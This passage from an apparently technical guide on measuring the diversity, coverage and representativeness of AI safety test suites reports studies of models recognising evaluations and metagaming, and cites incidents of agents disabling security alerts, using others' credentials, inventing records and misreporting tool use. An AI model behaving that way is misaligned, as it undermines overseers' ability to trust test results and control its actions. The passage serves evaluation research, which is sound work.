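| Every pair has a similarity of ⅓ | 0.67 | 0.59 | 3.46 |
| Two unrelated pairs of paraphrases, similarity 0.8 within each pair | 0.73 | 0.13 | 2.77 |
| Two unrelated pairs of exact duplicates | 0.67 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Four copies of one prompt | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Mean distance gives the same score to four loosely related prompts as to two pairs of duplicates, and a higher score to the paraphrases. The other two scores order them more sensibly, but geometric diversity is zero for the last two rows.

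The Vendi score is easy to trust too much because it looks like a count, but it depends on how similar the embedding model rates the prompts. For a suite of 20 fraud templates with 25 paraphrases each, the score is 20, as it should be, if the model treats paraphrases of a template as identical and different templates as unrelated. If the model instead gives paraphrases a similarity of 0.9, the score for the same prompts rises to 37. If it also gives different templates a similarity of 0.6, because they are all about fraud, the score falls to 10. The score also measures only how similar the texts are, so it is not the effective sample size, which depends on how the assistant responds.

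These scores may also change very little when a suite gains a prompt of a new form. Adding one unrelated prompt to the suite of 20 groups of identical prompts raises the Vendi score from 20 to only about 20.2, because the new prompt is one of 501. Adding 24 copies of that prompt would then raise the score to 21, although the copies test nothing new. The mean distance hardly changes in either case. A list of cells would show a newly filled cell after the first new prompt.

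### Whether diverse suites find more failures

Aghababaeyan and colleagues first checked whether diversity scores respond to diversity. They took sets of 100 images from a single class, such as deer, and gradually replaced some of them with images from other classes until each set contained all ten. They computed the embeddings with VGG-16, an existing image-recognition model. Geometric diversity rose with every added class. The average compression-based distance stayed between 0.9895 and 0.9913 whatever the set contained, and calculating it for a single set took about an hour. The researchers suspected that the compression program did not suit image data and dropped the measure.

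A standard deviation score measures how far the embeddings spread around their average. Its square is half the average squared distance between inputs, so it is another form of mean pairwise distance. When tested, the score mostly rose with the number of classes but sometimes dipped. One weakness is that two tight groups that are far apart can score higher than a set in which every input is different.

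The researchers next tested whether diverse sets reveal more faults, using six combinations of image classifier and dataset. Since a classifier may misclassify many images for the same reason, they grouped similar errors and counted each group as one fault, which gave between 85 and 187 faults per classifier. To check that the errors in a group shared a cause, they retrained two of the classifiers on most of the images in one group at a time. One classifier then got 67% of the remaining images in that group right, compared with 28% of the images in other groups, and the figures for the other classifier were similar.

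For each classifier, the researchers drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes. They calculated the rank correlation between the sets' diversity and the number of faults they revealed. The correlation was positive and statistically significant for geometric diversity in all 30 combinations of classifier and set size, but for standard deviation in only 10. For four of the six classifiers, the correlations for geometric diversity were between 0.25 and 0.39.

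The correlation is consistent but weak. At a value of 0.3, the more diverse of two random sets would reveal more faults only about 60% of the time, assuming diversity and fault counts are jointly normal. Part of the correlation may be an artifact of using the same VGG-16 features to measure diversity and to group the errors, since a set that is spread out among those features might reach more groups for that reason alone. To check for this, all the test images were grouped, including those that two of the classifiers got right. Sets that reached more of these groups did not reveal more faults, which makes an artifact less likely but doesn't rule it out.

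In the researchers' preliminary experiments, diversity did not correlate significantly with the plain error rate. They consider the error rate misleading because a test set that exposes the same fault repeatedly can have a high one. For the fraud assistant, this would mean that a diverse suite is better for finding different ways the assistant fails, but no better for estimating how often it fails. The researchers also discarded errors that belonged to no group (56 to 213 test images per classifier), but such isolated failures matter to a company that says its assistant never helps with fraud.

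### Choosing each test to be far from the last

Testers can also use distances to decide what to test next. In 2004 Chen, Leung and Mak proposed *adaptive random testing*, which starts with one random input. For every later test, the tester draws several random candidates and runs the one farthest from its nearest already-tested input. After testing a direct question about credit cards, the tester would choose a film script about driving licences over a paraphrase of the question. The method works best when failures cluster among neighbouring inputs.

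In 2011 Arcuri and Briand criticized the method in a paper titled "Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness?" One of their objections was that the number of distance calculations grows with the square of the number of tests. Choosing 1,000 tests, each from ten candidates, takes about five million comparisons. If the program under test runs in a fraction of a millisecond, a tester could use that time to run a huge number of random tests instead.

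The time needed to calculate distances matters less when testing language models, which may take seconds to answer and whose answers somebody has to judge. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, note that a computer can calculate the distances while the model is producing its answers. In their experiments, choosing 500 inputs from a pool of 1,000 took 67 seconds with compression-based distance and 1,648 seconds with test set diameter. To be worth using, the method still has to find more failures than random testing does.

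Yoon and colleagues tested that on 46 prompt templates from two collections of language tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and classifying reviews. GPT-4o answered the prompts from one collection and GPT-4o-mini those from the other. For each template, they used different methods to order the available inputs, then scored each order from 0 to 100 by how early the failures appeared. A random order scores about 50.

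Adaptive testing with compression-based distance improved on random order by an average of 7.24%, or 3.6 points on this scale. Test set diameter improved on random order by 7.0%. Both improvements were statistically significant. Two other versions of adaptive testing, one using embeddings and one using short runs of text, were not significantly better than random order.

The averages hide large differences between tasks, as these scores show.

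| Task | Random order | Compression-based distance | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 48.3 | 82.6 | 48.7 |
| Balancing brackets | 49.8 | 71.3 | 51.6 |
| Counting objects | 50.6 | 60.3 | 26.1 |
| Sorting descriptions into categories | 50.1 | 51.9 | 66.6 |
| Logical deduction with three objects | 49.9 | 35.6 | 45.5 |

Compression-based distance did worse than random order on 17 of the 46 tasks, eight of them by more than two points. On the counting task, the embedding method put most of the failures near the end, so a tester who stopped halfway would have found more failures by choosing at random. The researchers suggest that embeddings represent some inputs badly, such as strings of brackets. Length may also have affected the results. Compression-based distance tends to be large between a long text and a short one, and long lists of objects or directions may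 be harder for a model. If so, some of the improvement came from choosing difficult inputs rather than varied ones.

The failures in these experiments were wrong answers, so the results may not apply to an assistant that gives harmful ones. The results show that compression can work for text even though it failed for images, and that no single distance is best for every task.

Yoon and colleagues also tried measuring distance only from inputs that the model had passed, which avoids repeating successes but lets the tester stay close to a failure. With compression-based distance, this helped on 32 of the 46 tasks, although the average improvement was only about 1%. The researchers think a cluster of similar failures helps a developer recognise the pattern. Aghababaeyan and colleagues would count the same cluster as one fault and see little reason to keep looking there. The fraud suite's operator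 can sensibly use both approaches, spreading tests out until something fails and then testing near the failure to find out how far it extends.

### Coverage inside the model

Diversity of texts matters only if the model treats the texts differently. Some researchers therefore measure what happens inside the model. A neural network contains many small units called neurons, and each produces a number, its *activation*, for every input. *Neuron coverage* is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds some threshold on at least one test. Its inventors meant it to resemble statement coverage, the share of an ordinary program's statements that the tests run.

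The analogy is weak because almost every input uses almost every neuron to some extent. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) measured coverage on a small network that reads handwritten digits. The same 10,000 test images gave neuron coverage of 100% with a threshold of 0, 62% at 0.2 and 24% at 0.75. On another network, a tenth of the test images reached the same neuron coverage as the full set.

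Usman and colleagues then made sets of 800 images that showed one, two, three, five, seven or all ten digits. With a threshold of 0, neuron coverage was 100% on every set, so a tester could have left out nine of the ten digits and still reported complete coverage. Higher thresholds distinguished between the sets, and so did most of the other measures they tried, such as one that divides each neuron's usual range into sections and counts how many the tests reach.

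They also trained a network with a hidden fault by adding a white square to 600 of the 60,000 training images so that the network would read any digit with the square as a 7. Replacing a tenth of the clean test images with ones that had the square reduced the network's accuracy from 98.5% to 89.6%. The modified suite was clearly better because it contained the kind of input that revealed the fault, yet its neuron coverage was almost the same or slightly lower, depending on the threshold. Some of the more detailed measures did rise.

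Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared seven coverage measures of this kind with the faults that their random sets revealed. They found a significant positive correlation in only 18 of 210 combinations, and about five of those 18 would probably have appeared by chance. They also cite earlier studies in which coverage rose when testers added images altered to fool the network, but did not correlate significantly with the number of errors on ordinary images. The measures may therefore detect unusual inputs without showing whether the suite as a whole is good.

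### Coverage of safety-related representations

Large language models have far more neurons than these image classifiers, and most of what the neurons respond to has little to do with safety. *RACC* therefore measures coverage along a small number of directions in the model's internal state that are expected to be related to harm. It finds these directions by running a *calibration set* of 100 harmful prompts, balanced across the categories of an existing benchmark, through the model and recording its internal state in the middle layers. It then uses principal component analysis to find the 64 directions along which the states vary most.

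Each test prompt gets a score on every direction, which the designers call its *concept activation*. The score is *v*<sup>T</sup>(*h* − μ), where *v* is the direction, *h* is the model's internal state for the prompt and μ is the average state for the calibration set. The designers looked at the highest-scoring prompts for each of five directions and found that each group had a recognisable theme, such as weapons, self-harm or harassment at work.

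*RACC* combines these scores into six coverage criteria.

| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Safety feature coverage | Share of directions that at least one prompt activates strongly |
| Top-k feature coverage | Share of directions that are among the two strongest for at least one prompt |
| Feature intensity coverage | Share of ten levels of activation that the suite reaches, averaged over the directions |
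| Semantic cluster coverage | Share of 32 groups of calibration prompts that the suite reaches |
| Pairwise concept coverage | Share of all pairs of directions that one prompt activates together |
| Cluster boundary coverage | Share of the 32 groups with a test prompt far from the group's centre |

Pairwise concept coverage resembles pairwise feature coverage in combinatorial testing, except that nobody writes the list of features. Sixty-four directions give 2,016 pairs.

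To test the criteria, the designers started with a suite of harmful prompts and added the same number of prompts of four kinds. The new prompts were further harmful prompts, rewordings of existing prompts, harmless requests, or harmful prompts that had already got past the model's refusals. A good criterion should rise for the further harmful prompts and for those that had got past refusals, and hardly change for the other two kinds. The table shows the average change in the six criteria and five neuron-level measures for three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

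| Prompts added | SORRY-Bench: RACC | SORRY-Bench: neuron measures | OR-Bench-Toxic: RACC | OR-Bench-Toxic: neuron measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rewordings | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless requests | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Harmful prompts that had succeeded | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

The neuron measures rose most when the designers added harmless requests, so a tester who tried to maximise these measures would fill the suite with prompts outside the class. Harmless requests barely changed RACC's score, but repetition had a larger effect. On OR-Bench-Toxic, rewordings raised the score by more than half as much as new prompts did.

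Another experiment used the criteria to choose tests from a pool in which half the prompts were rewordings or harmless requests. When half the SORRY-Bench pool had been selected, 70% of the prompts chosen by the criteria were useful, compared with 25% of those chosen by the neuron measures. Random selection would have given about 50%.

The evidence that RACC favors prompts capable of causing failures is more mixed. The designers repeated part of the experiment on one model, Vicuna, with different settings. They report that prompts that had caused failures always raised the individual criteria more than ordinary harmful prompts did, but their published figures mostly show the opposite. The directions may also respond more to a prompt's subject than to its purpose. In one example, the prompt that raised pairwise concept coverage most was a harmless question about how the model protects user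 data from hackers.

RACC's scores also depend on the contents of the calibration set. In one experiment, the designers calibrated RACC on two categories of harm at a time and then scored suites of 100 prompts, with each suite drawn from two categories. The average score was 10% lower when only one category matched than when both did, and 25% lower when neither matched. All the suites contained the same number of categories, so the scores dropped because the calibration set lacked some of those categories. The designers consider this a strength because it shows that the criteria measure the intended concepts. It also means that RACC can undervalue prompts that would reveal a gap in the tester's list.

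If the operator calibrates RACC on short English questions about credit cards and driving licences, a fifteen-message conversation about a bank's security checks may add little to measured coverage, even if the assistant handles such conversations badly. Calibrating on a wider range of prompts would help, but the operator would have to know which forms of prompt to include. The designers tested RACC only on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The method also requires access to the model's internal state, which a company that rents its model from another developer usually doesn't have.

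### Choosing and checking a score

The best score depends on the decision the operator has to make. The Vendi score is the easiest to interpret when reporting a suite's variety, provided the report names the embedding model. Geometric diversity is better for choosing between two suites of the same size, but only after duplicates are removed, because a few near-duplicates can lower it sharply. To pick the next prompt, the operator needs only each candidate's distance to the nearest prompt already tested. Compression-based distance is worth trying when prompts contain code, tables or symbols. The mean distance is quick to calculate, but the fraud suite's score of 0.95 is a good reason not to rely on it.

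Irrelevant material can raise all the text-based scores. Adding a recipe, a football report and a string of random letters to the fraud suite would raise its scores without testing anything about fraud. The operator should apply its membership test before calculating a score, and should not treat the score as a target. It should also report the score beside the list of filled cells, because a diverse suite can still have poor coverage.

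The operator can check whether a score works by adding known duplicates and known new forms, much as RACC's designers did. Suppose it starts with 100 prompts, five wordings of each of the 20 requests. It makes three altered versions, each replacing one wording of every request. The replacements are fresh rewordings in the first version, Portuguese translations in the second, and film scripts in the third. All the versions have 100 prompts, so size cannot affect the comparison. The operator then calculates the Vendi score with two embedding models.

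| Version of the suite | What the score should do | Embedding model A | Embedding model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 14.0 | 13.2 |
| 20 fresh rewordings | Stay about the same | 14.1 | 13.3 |
| 20 Portuguese translations | Rise | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| 20 film scripts | Rise | 16.8 | 16.1 |

In this invented result, model A gives a sentence and its translation almost the same embedding, so its score does not reflect a change of language. The operator could use model B, or keep model A and count languages separately. The operator should repeat the check with several different sets of replacements, because a single set might raise or lower the score by chance. The check should also cover features other than language and format, such as conversation length, because a score that reflects one kind of change may miss another.

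A score that passes this check responds to the right changes in the prompts, but it may still not help find failures. If the operator has an earlier version of the assistant that sometimes helped with fraud, it can run a large pool of prompts on that version and record which ones cause failures. It can then use the score to order the pool, as Yoon and colleagues did, and see whether the failures appear sooner than in a random order. If they don't, the operator might as well choose prompts at random within each cell.

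## Measuring whether a suite represents the inputs a system will meet

An operator can calculate a diversity score from the prompts alone, but to find out whether a suite is representative, it must define a target population and then compare the suite with it. A definition such as "identity fraud requests that paying customers send between January and March, counting each request once" is precise enough for somebody else to check, while "real use" is too vague.

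Whether a suite is representative can depend on whether the operator counts requests or customers. Suppose one customer sends 300 fraud requests and 100 others send one each. If the operator counts requests, three-quarters of the population comes from that one customer, and a representative suite should mostly resemble what he writes. If the operator counts customers, he is one of 101. Both populations are legitimate, but a failure rate measured on one may be badly wrong for the other.

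Most coverage claims are also about future requests. The operator can only sample past requests or invent inputs, and both sources miss some of what the system will receive.

### Where to find realistic inputs

Production logs, the records of what users sent to a deployed system, are the closest match to later use, but even a large company's logs have gaps. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employees' conversations, the business version of ChatGPT, traffic from other companies' software, OpenAI's coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. They say their estimates best describe this filtered traffic. With the same exclusions, the fraud assistant's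 operator would never see a forged bank letter sent as an attachment, and might miss customers planning a crime, who may well prefer temporary chats.

Logs also depend on the system that produced them. If last year's assistant refused a customer's first message and the customer gave up, the logs don't contain the follow-up questions that a more permissive assistant would receive.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to logs and may use public conversations instead. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, studied WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them between April 2023 and May 2024 by giving people free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish their conversations. In a random subset of about 100,000, roughly 67% had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single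 greeting. Few involve an AI agent using tools over many steps. People who agree to publish their conversations may also avoid sensitive subjects, and someone planning identity fraud has a reason to decline.

Experts can list dangerous methods that have not appeared in any log. For example, a fraud investigator can describe how criminals get past a new kind of identity check before customers start asking about it. But the investigator knows mainly about detected frauds, and cannot say how often the assistant would encounter each one.

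Synthetic prompts, generated by a template or another model, can fill any cell the operator can describe. How often each kind of prompt appears depends on what the operator asked for or, if nobody specified, on what the model tends to write. Synthetic prompts are also usually tidier than real messages, which may contain half a copied email, an unrelated complaint and the actual question at the end.

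### How benchmark builders choose inputs

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Builders wrote at least some new items by hand in 43.3% of the benchmarks (about 193), reused items from earlier benchmarks in 42.6% (about 190), and generated items with language models in 31.2% (about 139). Many benchmarks combined several of these sources.

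The reviewers also recorded how the builders selected items. A benchmark could use more than one method, so the figures add up to more than 100%.

| Selection method | Share of benchmarks | Approximate number of 445 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted: define the range of tasks and deliberately choose items within it | 55.2% | 246 |
| Criterion: keep the items in a larger set that meet stated rules | 46.2% | 206 |
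| Random: define the range of tasks and draw items at random | 17.1% | 76 |
| Convenience only: take whatever data are readily available | 12.3% | 55 |

Only 7.0% of the benchmarks, about 31, relied on random selection alone. It is unclear how many used convenience sampling, because Bean and colleagues report in one place that a further 27.0% combined it with other methods, but elsewhere give 27.0% as the total that used it. These percentages are also approximate because two experts who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.

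One of the reviewers' examples shows the problem with choosing test items for convenience. Students sit AIME, an American mathematics exam, without calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses those questions does not predict how a model handles large numbers, which give language models more trouble. Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling, but there is no list of all reasoning tasks from which to sample for a benchmark of "reasoning". The fraud assistant's operator is better placed because it has logs to sample from.

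Safety datasets have similar gaps. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) were entirely in English. About half the datasets were handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them, and very few consisted of people's natural conversations with a model. Another 26 datasets came from templates. One of these, HolisticBias, combines 26 sentence templates with about 600 descriptions of people to produce 459,800 test cases, as happened on a much smaller scale in the fraud suite. Language models wrote 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023 in full.

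Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their prompts from older ones, so a gap in an early dataset can reappear in later ones. Röttger and colleagues doubt that templates and generated prompts can reproduce the messiness of real use. They add that the growing number of datasets about jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) may represent sophisticated attackers but not vulnerable people who mean no harm. Their review covers only public datasets and ends in 2024, so newer or private suites may be better.

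### Sampling and reweighting

To draw a random sample, the operator retrieves all the fraud requests it can find from its chosen period and has a program pick 500, giving every retrieved request the same chance. Apart from chance differences, the sample matches the retrieved requests on every feature, including those that nobody thought to list. It cannot contain requests that the membership test missed.

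The sampling program must pick the same unit that the operator named, such as a response or a conversation. OpenAI's researchers drew user messages at random and kept the conversation up to that point. With this method, a conversation with 15 eligible user messages is 15 times as likely to contribute to the sample as a conversation with one. The method suits a claim about responses but not one about conversations.

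In *stratified sampling*, the operator divides the population into cells and draws a separate random sample from each. This guarantees enough tests of a rare form, such as requests that arrive inside a pasted document. If that form makes up a larger share of the tests than of real use, the operator must reweight the results. The weighted failure rate is Σ *W*<sub>*c*</sub>*r*<sub>*c*</sub>, where *W*<sub>*c*</sub> is cell *c*'s share of the target population and *r*<sub>*c*</sub> is the failure rate in that cell.

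Suppose the operator draws 250 typed questions and 250 pasted documents, although pasted documents make up only 2% of real fraud requests, and runs the current version of the assistant on all 500.

| | Typed questions | Pasted documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Failures | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| Failure rate | 0.8% | 20% | 10.4% |
| Share of real requests | 98% | 2% | 100% |
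| Share × failure rate | 0.78% | 0.40% | about 1.2% |

The raw failure rate of 10.4% is almost nine times the weighted rate of 1.2%, because half the tests take a form that customers rarely use.

Raw failure rates can also make the worse model look better, as in the earlier comparison of two models on English and Portuguese requests. If a new version of the assistant fails on 25 of the pasted documents and 10 of the typed questions, its raw rate falls to 7%, but its weighted rate rises to about 4.1%.

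The operator needs reasonably accurate shares for this calculation. If pasted documents actually make up 10% of requests, the old version's weighted rate is 2.7%, not 1.2%. The tests within each cell must also resemble the real requests in that cell, so reweighting the 25 paraphrases of a template would not make them representative. Weighting cannot correct for an empty cell either. The original fraud suite contains no pasted documents, so there is no failure rate to multiply by their share.

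OpenAI's researchers suggest that future simulations might help with rare failures by oversampling conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely, then correcting for the oversampling. They warn that this would still miss failures that arise only from a new capability if nothing in the old conversations would lead the model to use it.

### Comparing the suite with real requests

An operator can measure how far an existing suite's mix of inputs differs from a sample of real requests. If the inputs are divided into cells, a simple measure is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each cell's share of the suite and its share of the population. For the suite in the table, the distance is ½(|0.50 − 0.98| + |0.50 − 0.02|) = 0.48, so the operator would have to move 48% of the tests from the rarer cell to the more common one to match real use.

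The same number limits how far the raw failure rate can be from the true one. If the failure rate within each cell is the same for the suite's prompts as for real requests, the two rates cannot differ by more than 48 percentage points. In the example, they differ by about nine.

The distance is hard to interpret when there are many cells. A suite of 500 prompts leaves at least 3,100 of the earlier 3,600 cells empty, so even a random sample could look very different from the population. The operator can find out how much of the distance is due to chance by drawing two random samples of 500 from the logs and measuring the distance between them. Comparing one feature at a time avoids most empty cells but can hide a mismatch. A suite might have the right shares of Portuguese requests and of film scripts, yet have every film script in English.

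A classifier can find differences that the list of cells leaves out. The operator labels 500 prompts from the suite and 500 real requests by source, trains a model on half of them to predict the source from the text, and tests it on the other half. Accuracy near 50% means the classifier could not tell the two sources apart, and accuracy near 100% means they differ in some obvious way. Paraphrases of one template should all go into the same half, or the classifier can score well by memorizing the template.

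A classifier given only whether each input is a typed question or a pasted document does best on the suite in the table by labeling typed questions "real" and pasted documents "suite". It would be right about 74% of the time (½ + ½ × 0.48). The same formula gives the highest possible accuracy for any two distributions, but an actual classifier may fall short of it, so 50% accuracy may only mean that the classifier is weak.

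High accuracy is not necessarily a problem either, because the classifier might be relying on a difference that doesn't affect the assistant, such as real customers leaving out full stops. The operator should read the real requests that the classifier identified most confidently, decide what the suite lacks, and test whether adding it changes the failure rate.

OpenAI's researchers used a related test on about 120,000 coding sessions from their own staff. They replayed each session with a new model while another model simulated the responses of software tools. They then gave GPT-5.4 the shared beginning of a session with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first, it picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulating model also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool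 responses and read-only access to network services. Because both endings followed the same beginning, the test measured how realistic the environment was, not whether the sessions were a representative sample of coding work.

Researchers who study image generators face a similar problem, because a generator that produces excellent pictures of only one breed of dog does not represent dogs. In 2020 Naeem and colleagues proposed a measure that they called coverage, although unlike coverage in the sense used so far, it needs no list of cells. Applied to prompts, it works as follows:

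1. Compute an embedding of every real request and every prompt in the suite.
2. For each real request, find the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour among the other real requests.
3. Count the request as covered if at least one prompt in the suite is within that distance.
4. Divide the number of covered requests by the total number of real requests.

The measure counts a real request as covered if at least one of its five nearest neighbours in the combined set comes from the suite. The number five is a choice, and a larger number makes the measure more lenient. If the suite and the sample of real requests are the same size and come from the same population, the chance that all five neighbours are real is about (½)<sup>5</sup>, or 3%, so the suite should cover about 97% of the requests. A suite that covers only 30% is therefore missing much of what customers send.

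An earlier measure drew the circles around the generated items instead. An item far from the rest of the suite gets a large circle, so a single bizarre prompt could appear to cover hundreds of real requests. Drawing the circles around the real requests prevents this. The operator can also count how many of its own prompts fall inside at least one circle, which shows how much of the suite resembles what customers write.

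Both counts depend on the embedding, which may not separate Portuguese requests from English ones. A form of request that makes up one in 1,000 can change the score by at most 0.1 percentage points, however dangerous it is, so the list of uncovered requests is more useful than the percentage.

### Checking predictions after release

A more direct way to check a suite is to use it to predict failure rates, then compare the predictions with the rates observed after release. OpenAI's researchers did this for several GPT-5 models by having each new model continue conversations that users had with its predecessor. They compared this method with using "challenging prompts", real messages that had previously caused misbehaviour. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time,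 and the challenging prompts did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

Replay was less successful at predicting rates. For GPT-5.4, it beat a guess of no change in only 11 of 20 categories, and it was no better on average. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

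When the researchers separated the two sources of error, they found that most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the real product, rather than from the choice of conversations. They estimate that the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the test software had behaved exactly like the product. For the fraud assistant, using last quarter's requests may therefore matter less than running them with the same instructions, tools and safeguards that customers get. But all these models belonged to one series, and the researchers caution against expecting the same accuracy when a new model can do something quite different.

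Predictions from WildChat were surprisingly accurate considering its age. They were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT conversations. Sheahan and Carroll found that the errors were about 37 times larger for six types of misbehaviour associated with agents, such as lying about the use of tools, than for the other types. Short chats seem to be a reasonable stand-in for other chats but not for long tasks.

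Public conversations may also be good enough for ranking models. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge responses to WildChat prompts and compared the results with published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. For the 11 models with both scores, the rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. The two methods use very different inputs, so they can't both represent the same population. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may mostly reflect common faults, such as poorly judged refusals, in which case we can infer little from the agreement about rare and serious ones.

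### OpenAI's sources of evidence

In *How we measure alignment*, published in late 2026, OpenAI describes how it combines several kinds of evidence about whether its models behave as intended.

| Method | What OpenAI does | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed evaluations | Runs the same tasks, built around known failures, on successive models | Models may recognise the tests, and tasks that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next |
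| Production observation | Monitors models during training and in real work | Users and tasks change, rare failures take a long time to appear, monitors miss some, and safeguards that block an action hide what would have followed |
| Replayed conversations | Has different models continue the same real conversations | Inconsistent responses from simulated tools can reveal that the setting is artificial |
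| Auditor agents | Lets AI agents search for misbehaviour, changing the task after each attempt | The results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often a failure occurs |

*OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a report on OpenAI's article by the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, describes the limits of auditor agents. An auditor that finds one failure after 10,000 attempts shows that the failure is possible, but it chose those attempts because they seemed likely to cause a failure. OpenAI's auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data.

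Observing a system in production can reveal failures that nobody would have listed in advance. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it thought the instruction included them. OpenAI acknowledges that its internal use reflects its own researchers' work and may not resemble use elsewhere.

Of the four methods, only replay can estimate a failure rate before release, and the population that the rate applies to must still be stated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence about coding work at OpenAI, but the fraud assistant's operator could not use it to estimate how often customers would get help with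 a forged licence, even if the assistant ran on Astra.

### Models that recognise a test

A suite can match real use in topic, language, form and length and still give the wrong failure rate if the model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose every prompt in the fraud suite mentions "Example Bank", which makes it look like a test, and the assistant refuses all requests that look like tests but helps with 5% of those that look real. It would refuse all 500 prompts. Reweighting could not correct the result, because the suite has no prompts that look real.

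Most evaluations are easy to recognise. OpenAI's researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation or ordinary use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The tests were often recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

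A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also looked for *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor it. Metagaming occurred in 62% to 76% of responses to alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. In replayed conversations, the rates on all their measures were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real conversations, which is a strong argument for building suites from real requests.

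Models may also recognise tests without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports training simple classifiers on the internal states of six models to separate test prompts from deployment prompts. At the best layer of each model, the classifier ranked a random test prompt above a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the information is in the model, but not that it affects what the model does. The classifiers may also have picked up ordinary differences in format between the two sets.

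Evidence is mixed on whether models behave better or worse when they recognise a test. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which models misbehaved more after researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, so the original tests had made the models look too safe. But OpenAI found that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. It thinks this depends partly on what the model believes the test is for. A model that thinks it is being tested on whether it can finish a task might ignore a warning that it would obey in real use. Because the bias can go either way, an operator cannot correct for it by simply adding a safety margin to the measured failure rate. OpenAI did find that models with better test scores tended to behave better in production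 too, so tests that models recognise may still be useful for comparing them.

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, argue that benchmarks overstate safety. They tested 37 models whose internal workings are public and found that outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points when the prompts described a hypothetical situation. On HarmBench, 21 of the 140 framing effects they measured were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about seven at the usual threshold. But a hypothetical framing can make a request seem less harmful as well as less real, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of recognising a test.

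Some developers now routinely check whether their models recognize when they are being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using another model to count how often Beam mentions being tested, both in safety evaluations and in deployment. The rates were similar except on jailbreak tests, where Beam sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting a jailbreak. Its developers consider this possibly beneficial. This method misses cases where Beam recognizes a test but does not mention it.

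Others try to make artificial tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes two techniques. In the first, a simulator drafts several versions of each step in a scenario, asks a copy of the tested model how to make them more realistic, and continues with the most convincing one. The second places the model inside software that coding agents normally use. Combining the two made tests more realistic than either alone. Such work may need to be repeated for each new model. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had.

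The fraud assistant's operator can test for this problem by taking 100 real requests and making a copy of each that looks like a test, for example by replacing the customer's bank with "Example Bank" and tidying the spelling. If the assistant refuses the copies clearly more often than the real requests, the 500 refusals in the original suite are poor evidence of how it treats customers.

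## Testing a class whose inputs an adversary chooses

Somebody who wants help with a crime can choose how to ask for it. If the assistant refuses a typed question, he can paste the question into a document, switch languages or spread the request over several messages. Once something works, he can keep using it and tell other people. A failure rate measured on logs of past requests is a poor guide to what he can get, because his requests are not a random sample of those logs.

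### The weakest cell

In the earlier example, the assistant failed on only about 1.2% of real fraud requests because pasted documents, which often made it fail, were rare. A fraudster who sends only pasted documents gets help 20% of the time, and if his attempts are independent, he has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If word spreads until half of all fraud requests arrive as pasted documents, the overall failure rate rises to 10.4%, although nobody has changed the assistant.

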